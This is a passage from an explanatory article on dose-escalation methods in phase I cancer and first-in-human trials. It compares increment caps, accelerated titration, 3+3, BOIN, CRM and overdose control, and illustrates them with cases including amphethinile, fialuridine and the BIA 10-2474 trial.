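The European Medicines Agency requires each company to state a maximum fold increase in dose but sets no standard figure. The protocol should also state the maximum number of cohorts. The company should base the size of the increases on how steep the dose-response curves from laboratory and animal studies are, and how uncertain. It should also consider how reliably doctors can detect a side effect before it becomes serious or irreversible, because small increases offer little protection if harm comes without warning. The company should adjust the increases as human results arrive, which may require a formal amendment unless the protocol already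 sets criteria for the change.

The agency also advises smaller increases when exposure rises faster than the dose, especially late in a trial. If each doubling of the dose quadruples exposure, the dose can rise by at most 41% before exposure more than doubles.

### The cost of small steps

Smaller steps take more time and more patients. The next table shows how many increases are needed to reach at least 100 times the first dose, and how many patients are needed if three take each dose, including the first.

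| Cap | Increases | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 7 | 24 |
| Modified Fibonacci ladder | 14 | 45 |
| One third each time | 17 | 54 |

If each cohort needs three weeks of observation, the last column also gives the trial's length in weeks. The Fibonacci ladder takes only three fewer steps than constant increases of one third, because its four larger steps reach only seven times the first dose.

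A small limit on dose increases mainly disadvantages patients in the early cohorts, who usually have no other treatment left. An earlier review of dose-escalation trials found that over 60% of patients took less than the dose doctors later recommended.

### Using drug levels to take fewer steps

Measuring the drug in patients' blood can reduce the number of dose steps. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (1988), in *A phase I and pharmacokinetic study of amphethinile*, tried this with a new drug that stops cells from dividing. Other researchers had noticed that, for several cancer drugs, the total exposure in people at the MTD was close to the exposure in mice at a dose that kills 10% of them. Smith and colleagues measured that exposure in mice and used it as a target. While patients' exposure was below 5% of the target, the dose could rise as much as fivefold. The increases became smaller as exposure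 approached the target.

| Dose (mg/m²) | Increase | Average exposure, as a share of the target | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | – | Too low to measure | None |
| 200 | Fivefold | 4% | One seizure, during a rapid injection |
| 400 | Double | 13% | Brief feeling of warmth |
| 800 | Double | 51% | Nausea and lethargy in all six patients, severe pain in three |
| 1,200 | 50% | 76% | Two of three patients died |

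After the seizure, the doctors switched to slow infusions. They raised the dose above 800 mg because four of the six patients at that level had less than half the target exposure. The first patient at 1,200 mg had severe nausea, lost his hair and had a low white-cell count, but recovered. The second, who had a very large abdominal tumour, developed internal bleeding two days after treatment and died. The third had a stroke 12 hours after treatment and died the next day. A post-mortem found a diseased patch in his main artery and clots in his brain, spleen and kidneys.

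Smith and colleagues concluded that the drug or the liquid that carried it had contributed to both deaths. They gave the liquid alone to six other patients, who had no side effects, so they blamed the drug and ended the trial.

Measuring drug levels saved time. The trial reached its top dose in four increases, and Smith and colleagues estimate that the Fibonacci ladder would have needed nine or ten and another 9 to 12 months. But higher exposure did not explain the deaths. The two men who died had 62% and 49% of the target exposure, while the survivor at the same dose had 115%. A rule based on exposure protects patients only from harm that depends on exposure. Three people had already had severe pain at 800 mg, which the exposure figures had not predicted either.

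It is unclear whether smaller steps would have saved the two men. The fatal increase was the smallest in the trial, and the Fibonacci ladder would eventually have reached nearly the same dose. But it would first have included doses of about 500, 660 and 880 mg, and treating more patients at those doses might have given the doctors more warning. Smith and colleagues call for caution in the later stages of a trial but say that no method can foresee highly unpredictable effects.

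Using drug levels to guide the dose never became common. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues examined 84 first trials of targeted cancer drugs and found that 1% did this (*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, 2012).

### Larger steps at the start

*Accelerated titration* is a more popular way to save time, and 42% of the trials in that review used it. A trial begins with large steps and one patient per dose, then switches to smaller steps and normal cohorts at the first signs of harm. The berubicin trial began this way.

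Simon and colleagues, who proposed the method, tested it by simulating 1,000 trials for each of their 20 real ones, with the same estimated steepness and variability. They compared a standard design, with three to six patients per dose and 40% increases, with three faster designs that began by giving each new dose to a single patient. This fast stage ended when one patient had a DLT or two had moderate side effects, and the trial then continued like the standard one. Patients in the faster designs could also move to a higher dose in their next course if their last course had caused at most mild side effects.

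The table shows the average number of patients per trial, grouped by their worst side effect over three courses. It leaves out patients whose worst side effect was moderate.

| Design | All patients | At most mild | Dose-limiting | Worse than dose-limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Single patients, 40% steps | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Single patients, doubling | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
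| Single patients, doubling, with later courses also counting towards the switch | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

Treating one person per dose accounts for most of the reduction in the number of patients, even with 40% steps. Doubling the dose reduces the number by about four more, but 1.3 more patients have the worst side effects. The main advantage of doubling is a shorter trial, because it needs fewer cohorts. Counting side effects from a patient's second and third courses can end the fast stage sooner, which removes most of the extra harm and requires almost no additional patients. All four designs were about equally accurate at finding the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

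The faster designs harm a larger share of patients. About 18% of patients in the standard design had a dose-limiting or worse side effect, compared with about 45% in the design in the last row. Simon and colleagues consider this trade-off fair because, in each trial, about 18 fewer people take a dose that is probably too low to help them, while about two more have a serious side effect. Someone who considers a severe side effect much worse than a missed chance of benefit could reasonably disagree.

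Researchers still use these designs. *Phase 1 studies of the indenoisoquinolines LMP776 and LMP744* describes how the US National Cancer Institute tested two related cancer drugs with them. Later courses counted towards the switch for LMP776 but not for LMP744. Another version, which the US Food and Drug Administration recommends, doubles the dose in the fast stage and raises it by 50% afterwards. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* uses simulations to compare several versions with a method that limits the probability of an overdose using a statistical model, and favours the model-based method.

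Designs that raise the dose faster do not always test fewer dose levels. Le Tourneau and colleagues found a median of eight dose levels in trials with accelerated titration and six in trials with the 3+3 design. Researchers may choose accelerated titration when they expect to start further below the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), in which case the two groups of trials are not directly comparable.

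The danger of large early steps depends mostly on how steeply toxicity rises with dose. In 12 of Simon and colleagues' 20 cases, the faster designs that used 40% steps, or that doubled the dose and counted later courses, added at most one patient with the worst side effects. They added more than three such patients in the three cases with the highest values of b, all above 5. With b = 9, a single doubling could raise the risk of a DLT from 1% to 84%, and the one patient treated at the lower dose would almost certainly have shown no warning signs.

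## Deciding whether to go up, stay or come down

An increment cap limits how far the next dose can rise, but whether it rises at all depends on the last cohort's results. Those results are usually counts of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) in three to six people, which leave the true risk very uncertain. Dosing rules differ mainly in how much other information they add to the count.

### How little a small cohort shows

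Suppose a dose causes a DLT in a proportion p of patients. Three patients will all escape one with probability (1 − p)³. Even when p is 63%, this happens 5% of the time, so three patients without a DLT are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true risk up to 63%. The limit falls slowly as more patients take the dose without a DLT:

| Patients, all without a DLT | Highest compatible risk |
|---|---|
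| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |

Bayesian methods express the same uncertainty as a probability. They combine a *prior*, which is how likely each value seemed beforehand, with the data to give a *posterior*. If every risk from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the trial and three patients are then treated without a DLT, the posterior probability that the risk is above 30% is 24%.

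A few DLTs also leave the risk uncertain. Jaki and colleagues calculate that two DLTs among six patients are compatible with a risk anywhere from 4.3 to 77.7%.

### The 3+3 design

The 3+3 design uses only the results at the current dose. In the basic version, three patients start the same dose at least seven days apart, and the doctors then follow a short table:

| Patients with a DLT | Decision |
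|---|---|
| None of 3 | Go up one level |
| 1 of 3 | Treat three more at the same dose |
| 1 of 6 | Go up one level |
| 2 or more, of 3 or of 6 | Stop |

When the trial stops, doctors usually take the next dose down as the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). In one variant, they first treat more patients at that dose to bring its total to six.

There are two ways for the trial to go up from a dose. Either none of the first three patients has a DLT, with probability (1 − p)³, or exactly one does, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and then none of the next three does. Adding the two gives:

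probability of going up = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| True risk of a DLT | Probability of going up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

At a dose with a 30% risk, the trial is about as likely to go up as to stop. At a dose that harms half the patients, it still has a one-in-six chance of going up. The trial can also stop too early, which happens 29% of the time at a dose with a 20% risk.

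These errors add up over several doses. Take an invented list of five doses with true risks of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. The formula gives the chance that the trial will name each one as the MTD:

| True risk at the dose | Chance of being named as the MTD |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 5% |

In the remaining 3% or so of trials, even the lowest dose appears too toxic. If the doctors accepted a 30% risk, they would find the right dose in about a quarter of trials and choose a weaker one in about two thirds.

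The doctors cannot correct this by stating the risk they will accept, because the design does not use that figure. Teams aiming for 20% and 35% follow the same table.

### Comparing the count with two boundaries

The *Bayesian optimal interval design* (BOIN) is nearly as simple to run, but it lets the team choose a target risk. The team takes everyone who has had the current dose, works out the share with a DLT, and compares that share with two fixed boundaries. Barnett, George and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*, give the formulas:

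boundary for going up = ln[(1 − φ₁) ÷ (1 − φ)] ÷ ln[φ(1 − φ₁) ÷ (φ₁(1 − φ))]

boundary for coming down = ln[(1 − φ) ÷ (1 − φ₂)] ÷ ln[φ₂(1 − φ) ÷ (φ(1 − φ₂))]

Here φ is the target, φ₁ is the highest risk at which the dose is clearly too low, and φ₂ is the lowest risk at which it is clearly too high. φ₁ and φ₂ are usually 60% and 140% of the target, so for a target of 0.30 they are 0.18 and 0.42. The first formula gives 0.158 ÷ 0.669, or 0.236, and the second gives 0.188 ÷ 0.525, or 0.358. The trial goes up if the observed share is 0.236 or less, comes down if it is above 0.358, and otherwise stays.

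At the lower boundary, where 23.6% of patients have had a DLT, the result is equally probable whether the true risk is 18% or 30%. Below it, the result is more probable with a risk of 18%, so the dose is more likely to be too low. The upper boundary separates 30% from 42% in the same way. As *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* explains, the boundaries are chosen to minimise the probability of a wrong move, assuming the true risk is one of these three values.

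All the calculation takes place before the trial. The doctors receive a table of counts, here for a target of 30%:

| Patients so far at this dose | Go up | Stay | Come down | Come down and never return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 DLTs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
| 12 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 or more |

*Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* gives an example with six patients. The dose goes up if one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a rate of 0.167, and stays the same if two do, a rate of 0.333. The 3+3 design would stop the trial after two DLTs in six patients, even though 33% is close to the target rate.

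During the trial, BOIN uses only the results at the current dose, as the 3+3 design does. At the end, it combines the results from all doses, adjusting the estimates so that the risk never falls as the dose rises, and then chooses the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

### When a dose is barred for good

A BOIN trial that comes down from a dose after two DLTs in three patients may return to it later. The last column of the table adds the *elimination rule* that Barnett and colleagues use in their design for drugs with delayed effects, with the same 95% threshold.

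The rule starts by assuming that every risk is equally likely. After y DLTs in n patients, the probability that the true risk exceeds 30% equals the chance of at most y successes in n + 1 independent tries that each have a 30% chance of success. For three DLTs in three patients, this is the chance that four tries don't all succeed, which is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%.

| DLTs | Probability that the risk exceeds 30% | Barred? |
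|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 91.6% | No |
| 3 of 3 | 99.2% | Yes |
| 3 of 6 | 87.4% | No |
| 4 of 6 | 97.1% | Yes |
| 4 of 9 | 85.0% | No |
| 5 of 9 | 95.3% | Yes |

This standard of proof is demanding. A dose that harms half the patients who take it has only a one in eight chance of being barred after the first cohort of three.

*Backfilling Cohorts in Phase I Dose-Escalation Studies* (2022) specifies that the trial ends without recommending a dose if the rule bars the lowest one. Barnett and colleagues set the threshold for the lowest dose at 80% instead of 95% because there is no lower dose to move to. By the calculation above, two DLTs in the first three patients would then be enough to end the trial.

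### Fitting a curve to every result

The *continual reassessment method* (CRM), which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, uses the results from all doses at once. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) explains the principle that each patient should receive the dose the researchers would name as the MTD if the trial ended at that moment.

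Before the trial, the doctors write down a *skeleton*, their best guess of the risk at each dose. One common version of the method then raises every guess to the same power:

risk at a dose = (guessed risk)^a

At the start, a is 1 and the curve matches the guesses. Results without DLTs push a above 1, which lowers the estimated risk at every dose, and DLTs push a down. After each cohort, a computer updates a and finds the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. The model uses only the guessed risk for each dose, not the number of milligrams.

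Brock's *escalation*, the guide to a free program for designing trials, gives an example with five doses, guessed risks of 5, 10, 25, 40 and 60%, and a target of 25%. Three patients take dose 2 and none has a DLT. The probability of that result is (1 − 0.1^a)³. The prior for the logarithm of a is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.34. Combining the two gives a posterior mean of 0.62 for the logarithm, so a becomes about 1.85. The estimate for dose 4 then falls from 40% to 0.4^1.85, or 18%.

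The next table shows this update and a second one, which assumes that the next three patients take dose 3 and one of them has a DLT.

| Dose | Guessed risk | After 0 of 3 at dose 2 | After 1 of 3 at dose 3 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% | 24% |
| 4 | 40% | 18% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% | 59% |

After the first cohort, dose 4 has the estimated risk closest to 25%, so the model's recommended move is straight from dose 2 to dose 4. Brock remarks that clinicians are unlikely to feel comfortable with that. If the design forbids skipping untested doses, the next cohort takes dose 3. One DLT in that cohort brings the parameter *a* back to 1.04, and the trial stays at dose 3.

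The jump happens because a single number controls the whole curve. Results from three patients at dose 2 lowered the estimate for dose 5 from 60% to 39%, although nobody had taken dose 3, 4 or 5. The information about those doses came from the assumed shape of the curve.

A second parameter would also let the curve's steepness vary. Brock writes in *Continual Reassessment Method* that one parameter is generally considered too few to describe the whole range of doses but enough to find the dose nearest the target. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) add in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* that one-parameter models tend to raise the dose faster, which shortens the trial but exposes patients to more risk.

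### Real trials that skipped levels

Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial with possible doses of 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre a day and a target risk of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) of 33%. Three patients took 0.5 mg without a DLT. The model then recommended 6 mg, twelve times as much. The doctors chose 3 mg instead, which was still a sixfold increase and skipped the 1 mg level. One of the three patients at 3 mg had a DLT. Twelve patients then took 5 mg, four of them had DLTs, and 5 mg became the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). The final estimate of the DLT risk at 6 mg was 53%.

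Nobody prevented the jump in a trial that Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, reconstruct from its published results. It had six dose levels, a target risk of 30% and no rule against skipping. It began at level 3:

| Cohort | Level | Patients | DLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Half of the 22 patients had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). The doctors recommended dose level 3, where three of twelve patients had been harmed. Oron and Hoff recalculated the model's estimates and found that they favoured level 2, which no patient had taken. The statistician who advised the trial could not recall why the doctors overruled the model.

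A cap of one level would have sent the second cohort to level 4. Judging by later results at that level, several of those patients would probably have had DLTs too, but nobody would have received level 6 at that stage. Researchers had proposed such a cap in 1995, nine years before this trial was published. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) still limits the rise to one level, even when its model recommends more.

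### Setting a limit on the probability of an overdose

The continual reassessment method considers a dose slightly above the target as good as one slightly below it. *Escalation with overdose control* (EWOC) treats overdosing as worse than underdosing. It estimates a posterior distribution for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and gives the next patient the dose whose probability of exceeding the MTD equals a chosen bound, often 25%.

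Suppose the posterior for the MTD is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the MTD follows a normal distribution. Let its median be 40 mg and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. In a normal distribution, a quarter of the probability lies more than 0.6745 standard deviations below the mean. A bound of 25% therefore gives:

dose = 40 × e^(−0.6745 × 0.5) = about 28.5 mg

The dose depends on both the bound and the uncertainty:

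| Bound | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.1 mg | 29.0 mg |
| 25% | 28.5 mg | 33.8 mg |
| 50% | 40 mg | 40 mg |

As results accumulate and the uncertainty shrinks, the dose moves closer to 40 mg even if the best estimate stays the same. A learning controller's lower confidence bound works similarly, but engineers often subtract two standard deviations, which here would give 14.7 mg and a 2.3% probability of exceeding the MTD. Cancer doctors accept a much larger chance of exceeding it because a dose that is too low may do nothing for a dying patient.

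Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, show that setting a bound of α means counting each milligram above the MTD as (1 − α) ÷ α times as bad as a milligram below it. With a bound of 25%, a milligram above is three times as bad, and with a bound of 50%, the two are equally bad.

If the protocol allows only certain doses, the trial uses the highest one that meets the limit. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of ceritinib, mainly in lung cancer, that gave the next patient the largest dose with less than a 25% probability of having a DLT risk above 33%. This is equivalent to limiting the probability that the dose exceeds the MTD, because a dose exceeds the MTD exactly when its DLT risk exceeds the target.

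Overdose control still needs a cap on dose increases, as a simulated trial of the cancer drug fluorouracil shows. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* (Wheeler, 2016) allowed doses from 140 to 425 mg/m² and assumed beforehand that the maximum tolerated dose was equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The first patient took 140 mg/m² without a dose-limiting toxicity, and the second received 211 mg/m², an increase of 51%.

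The first patient's result did not affect the size of that step. In this model, the risk at the lowest dose and the MTD are separate unknowns, so a result at the lowest dose does not change the posterior for the MTD. The figure of 211 mg is the point a quarter of the way up the range.

A wider range makes the first step larger. Tighiouart and Rogatko report a real trial of another cancer drug, R115777, with a range of 60 to 600 mg and a starting bound of 30%. Without a cap, the formula would put the second patient at 222 mg, 3.7 times the first dose. The uncertainty also shrank slowly, and after 33 patients the 95% interval for the MTD still ran from about 160 to 536 mg.

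### Never going up right after a toxicity

A patient could reasonably object to a higher dose than the one that just harmed the previous patient. Statisticians call a design *coherent* if it never raises the dose right after a patient has a DLT and never lowers it right after a patient has none. Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that overdose control is coherent as long as the bound stays fixed.

Many trials raise the bound as they proceed. A low bound protects patients early on, when the MTD is very uncertain. Later, the team can accept a higher one. The R115777 trial raised its bound from 30 to 50% in small steps. Raising the bound increases the dose, and this increase can outweigh the reduction that a DLT causes.

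In the log-normal example, the last patient took 28.5 mg. Suppose that patient has a DLT, which lowers the median from 40 to 38 mg and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.48. If the bound stays at 25%, the next dose falls to 27.5 mg, but if the team raises the bound to 30% at the same time, the next dose rises to 29.5 mg.

Wheeler proves that a large enough increase in the bound will always raise the dose right after a DLT, provided the model still gives some probability to an MTD above the current dose. His simulations show that a small increase can be enough. In the fluorouracil example, the 24th patient had a DLT at 260 mg. With the bound fixed at 25%, the next patient received 252 mg; with a bound of 30%, that patient would have received more than 260 mg. Real trials have raised the bound by 4 or 5 percentage points at a time.

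The danger grows during the trial, because each new result moves the posterior less, while a change in the bound takes full effect at once. A confident prior causes the same problem much earlier. With only six dose levels, the wrong move is also larger, at least 57 mg in Wheeler's example. Wheeler recommends raising the bound only when there has been no DLT, which keeps the design coherent.

The continual reassessment method can also lose coherence. It cannot recommend going up after a DLT if the current dose is the one the model chose, but caps and cautious starting doses often hold a trial below that dose. Oron and Hoff describe a 15-level trial in which this happened. It started at level 1, and after four cohorts without a DLT the model's estimate of the MTD was level 12. The researchers agreed to skip from level 4 to level 7. Both patients there had DLTs, but the model's estimate fell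 only to level 9, so it still recommended going up.

The researchers paused the trial, switched to a two-parameter model and changed the decision rule to penalise toxicity more heavily. The trial resumed at level 6, where two of nine patients had DLTs, and level 6 became the MTD. The second parameter may not have been enough by itself to bring the dose down. Brock's guide refits the same results with a two-parameter model and picks the dose closest to the target, which is still level 7.

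Doctors can also override a design in the other direction. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of rViscumin, a protein that kills cancer cells, in which the 26th patient had a DLT at 4,800 nanograms per kg. The safety committee then decided that an earlier patient's severe fatigue should no longer count as a DLT because it had passed within a day. This lowered the estimated risks, and the committee gave the next patient 5,600 nanograms per kg. That dose eventually became the MTD, with an estimated risk of 16%. The reclassification may have been medically sound, but the committee made it while deciding whether to go up. A protocol can reduce the temptation to reclassify side effects by defining in advance how long one must last to count as a DLT.

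Coherence alone guarantees little. A design that doubled the dose after every patient without a DLT would satisfy half the definition while exposing patients to enormous risks. BOIN can break coherence defensibly, because it uses the results from everyone treated at the current dose. Suppose a dose had no DLTs in its first three patients and the trial later returns to it. If one of the next three has a DLT, the total is one in six, and the dose goes up under BOIN's table.

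### Simplicity against accuracy

The main argument for the 3+3 design is that doctors can explain it to a patient in a minute, apply it without a statistician and see at once if someone has made a mistake. It also tends to harm fewer people during the trial. In simulations from *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the share of patients given doses above the MTD was 15 percentage points lower with 3+3 than with the continual reassessment method, and 11 points lower than with BOIN.

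In the same simulations, this caution made the 3+3 design less accurate. It found the right dose 35% of the time, while the other two designs found it about 60% of the time. North, Kocher and Sasieni (2019), in *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, also find that the 3+3 design often causes fewer DLTs. They attribute this to its slow dose increases, which also lead to poor estimates of the MTD.

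Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose harm counts. A design that rarely goes too high protects the people in the trial from side effects, but it gives many of them too little of the drug to help, which is why O'Quigley and Conaway consider the standard designs unethical. Park and colleagues stress that choosing the wrong dose also affects people outside the trial, because a larger number of patients will take that dose in the next one. Jaki and colleagues conclude that rules such as 3+3 "cannot be recommended".

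The 3+3 design is also harder to follow in practice than on paper, because cohorts don't always have the planned size. Patients drop out, or doctors add another patient to understand a puzzling side effect. About a quarter of the cohorts that Park and colleagues examined were not the planned size. The 3+3 design has no rule for one DLT in four patients, so doctors have to improvise. With BOIN, they compare the observed DLT rate of 25% with the design's boundaries and stay at the same dose.

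Oron and Hoff make the best case against the models. They note that researchers judge these designs by averages over thousands of simulated trials, but a hospital runs only one. Because the model always sends the next cohort to the dose that looks best, the first few patients have a disproportionate influence. If the people most sensitive to the drug happen to come first, the trial may settle on a dose that is too low. In their simulations, the number of cohorts treated at the true MTD varied widely from one trial to the next, and reordering the same patients could change it.

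They prefer up-and-down designs, which use only the most recent results and keep moving between neighbouring doses. In their simulations, these designs found the MTD about as often as the model-based designs did. This is a stronger challenge to model-based designs than a defence of 3+3, because up-and-down designs offer similar accuracy without fitting a curve.

The two sides also disagree about what happens as a trial enrolls more patients. Wheeler and colleagues expect a one-parameter model to reach a reliable estimate of the MTD even if its curve is wrong at other doses. Oron and Hoff reply that, for most realistic curves, the mathematics guarantees only that the trial will end up in a range around the target, which may contain several doses. With the 10 to 40 patients of a typical trial, neither guarantee matters much, because the uncertainty from such small counts is larger than the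 difference between the methods.

Some trials start with a simple rule and switch to a model after the first DLT. The rViscumin trial treated ten patients one at a time, raising the dose from 10 to 3,200 nanograms per kg without a DLT. The 11th patient had one, and the trial then switched to the continual reassessment method. Wheeler and colleagues calculate that a 3+3 design would have treated at least 36 patients below the MTD. North and colleagues designed STARPAC, a pancreatic cancer trial, in a similar way. It starts at the second of five dose levels and goes up one level once a patient has had two weeks of treatment at the current one, provided nobody has had a DLT. After the first DLT, the trial uses a model to choose doses, still without skipping levels.

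Much of the distrust of models comes from not knowing what they will recommend. A statistician can easily fix this before a trial starts by listing the model's recommendation for every possible result in the first few cohorts. Wheeler and colleagues call these lists *dose transition pathways*. Doctors can then read the recommendations from a table, much as they would with 3+3, and change the design if they find one they would refuse to follow. In the leukaemia trial, a list covering just the first cohort would have shown the jump from 0.5 to 6 mg before anyone took the drug.

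## Waiting long enough before the next step

A rule can respond only to harm that has already appeared. Suppose a dose makes people ill seven weeks after they start taking it, and a trial starts a new group on a higher dose every two weeks. By the time the first patient falls ill, three more groups have started. The newest group is taking 2.4 times the harmful dose if each step raised the dose by a third, or eight times if each step doubled it.

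Harm from a dose can appear after the decision to raise the dose, for two reasons. The damage may take time to develop, or the drug may build up in the body, so that the same daily dose produces a higher level in the second week than on the first day. Blood tests can reveal build-up early, but they may show nothing unusual while slow damage is developing.

### Late harm: fialuridine

Fialuridine was a drug for hepatitis B. Attarwala describes a pilot study in which 43 patients took it for two or four weeks with no sign of liver damage on initial examination. In a longer trial by the US National Institutes of Health, one patient suddenly developed liver damage and a dangerous excess of lactic acid in week 13. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but too late to prevent severe liver damage in seven patients. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

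Fialuridine probably damaged the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times as high, but nobody had treated them for long enough in the right conditions. Researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks with hepatitis B. The first eight weeks went well, but from week 12 the animals lost weight and their mitochondria showed damage.

A larger pilot study would not have helped. Even 4,000 patients treated for four weeks could not have shown what happens in week 13.

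### Build-up under repeated dosing

A drug's *half-life* is the time the body takes to remove half of it. If a patient takes the next dose before the last one has gone, the new dose adds to what remains. Just before each new dose, a fraction r = 2^(−interval ÷ half-life) of the previous amount is left. The amount in the body just after a dose is therefore 1 + r + r² + … times a single dose, and this sum approaches:

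build-up factor = 1 ÷ (1 − 2^(−interval ÷ half-life))

The table applies this to an imaginary drug taken once a day. Amounts are multiples of a single dose, measured just after a dose.

| Half-life | After 3 doses | After 5 doses | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 24 hours | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 72 hours | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 1 week | 2.7 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

If a drug has a half-life of 72 hours, taking 10 mg a day eventually produces the same peak as a single dose of 48 mg. It takes about 3.3 half-lives, or ten days, to reach 90% of that peak. If researchers observe each group for only three days, they will see the drug reach only half of its final peak.

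This illustration does not model fialuridine or the drug in the next case. It assumes that the half-life is the same at every dose. If the body's capacity to remove the drug is overloaded, the half-life grows as the drug level rises, and more of the drug builds up than the formula predicts.

### The BIA 10-2474 trial

BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. The Portuguese company Bial hoped to use it mainly against nerve pain and hired Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, to test it in healthy volunteers. Two French inquiries examined what happened. The French medicines agency, ANSM, set up a committee of medical experts, which wrote the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016). Two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), investigated how the companies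 had run the trial and published their findings in *Enquête sur des incidents graves*.

The first part tested single doses of 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg between July and October 2015. Each group had six people on the drug and two on placebo, and nobody had a serious side effect. Twelve more volunteers took 40 mg twice, about three weeks apart, once fasting and once after breakfast, also without serious harm.

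In the second part, new groups of the same size were to take the drug every day for ten days:

| Daily dose | Dates | Increase | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 6–15 October 2015 | – | 25 mg |
| 5 mg | 28 October–6 November | Double | 50 mg |
| 10 mg | 17–26 November | Double | 100 mg |
| 20 mg | 9–18 December | Double | 200 mg |
| 50 mg | From 6 January 2016 | 2.5 times | 250–300 mg when dosing stopped |

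A sixth group would have taken 100 mg a day. The only possible sign of trouble in the first four groups was blurred vision. Two volunteers on 10 mg had it twice, for 10 to 30 minutes each time. The trial's doctors thought it unimportant, and nobody on 20 mg had it.

On 10 January, the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer became ill and went to hospital that evening. At eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other seven their sixth dose. By then the first volunteer had been in hospital for more than ten hours and had become much worse, but d'Autume and Duhamel found that Biotrial's staff had not asked the hospital for news. The staff also had not told the other volunteers how ill the first volunteer was or asked whether they wanted to continue. The companies suspended the trial that afternoon and informed the medicines agency three days later.

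The first volunteer was brain-dead within three days of falling ill. Four of the other five people on the drug also developed symptoms. All five who fell ill had headaches, three lost coordination, three had disturbed consciousness and two had memory problems. Two of the survivors got worse for several days and still had symptoms when they left hospital. Brain scans of four volunteers, including the one who died, showed damage in the same unusual places, mainly the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the pons, in the brainstem. The sixth person had no symptoms, although some later accounts count all six as injured.

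The inquiries disagree about what Biotrial believed that night. ANSM's committee inferred from the decision to give the sixth dose that the company had not thought the drug could be responsible. The inspectors report that Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when the volunteer went to hospital, which makes the decision to give that dose harder to defend. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*, Biotrial firmly rejected the inspectors' conclusions and said the inspectors had not given it a fair chance to respond.

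### The last step

Both inquiries found that the trial had followed the rules of the time, but both criticised the increase from 20 to 50 mg. The trial had doubled the dose while it was low and then multiplied it by 2.5 near the top, and the committee thought the larger multiples should have come at the lower doses. It thought the increase to 50 mg had probably contributed a good deal to the accident.

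A cap of 100% would have limited the dose to 40 mg, which might not have been safe either. Ten daily doses of 40 mg total 400 mg, more than any of the injured volunteers had taken.

The companies also chose the 50 mg dose without the information they needed. Nineteen days passed between the last 20 mg dose and the first 50 mg dose, but when they made the choice, their newest measurements of drug levels came from the 10 mg group. The protocol allowed this. The missing 20 mg results mattered because exposure began to rise faster than the dose at about 20 mg a day. At 50 mg, some volunteers' drug levels were still rising at the fifth and sixth doses. The highest single doses had given a partial warning, since the half-life lengthened and exposure rose faster than the dose. But even after a single 100 mg dose, the average half-life was only about 10 hours, too short for levels to keep rising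 for so long.

Another set of results should have led the companies to reconsider the whole plan. Animal studies had suggested that blocking FAAH completely in people would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg was almost enough in the volunteers. The 50 mg group was therefore taking about ten times the dose needed, and the planned 100 mg would have been about twenty times.

### Competing explanations

The committee thought a dosing error very unlikely, and later tests showed the capsules were pure. The committee also rejected infection, a reaction with food or other drugs, and a shared genetic trait as explanations. About 38% of people carry both forms of FAAH, for example, but the chance that all six volunteers would do so is 3 in 1,000.

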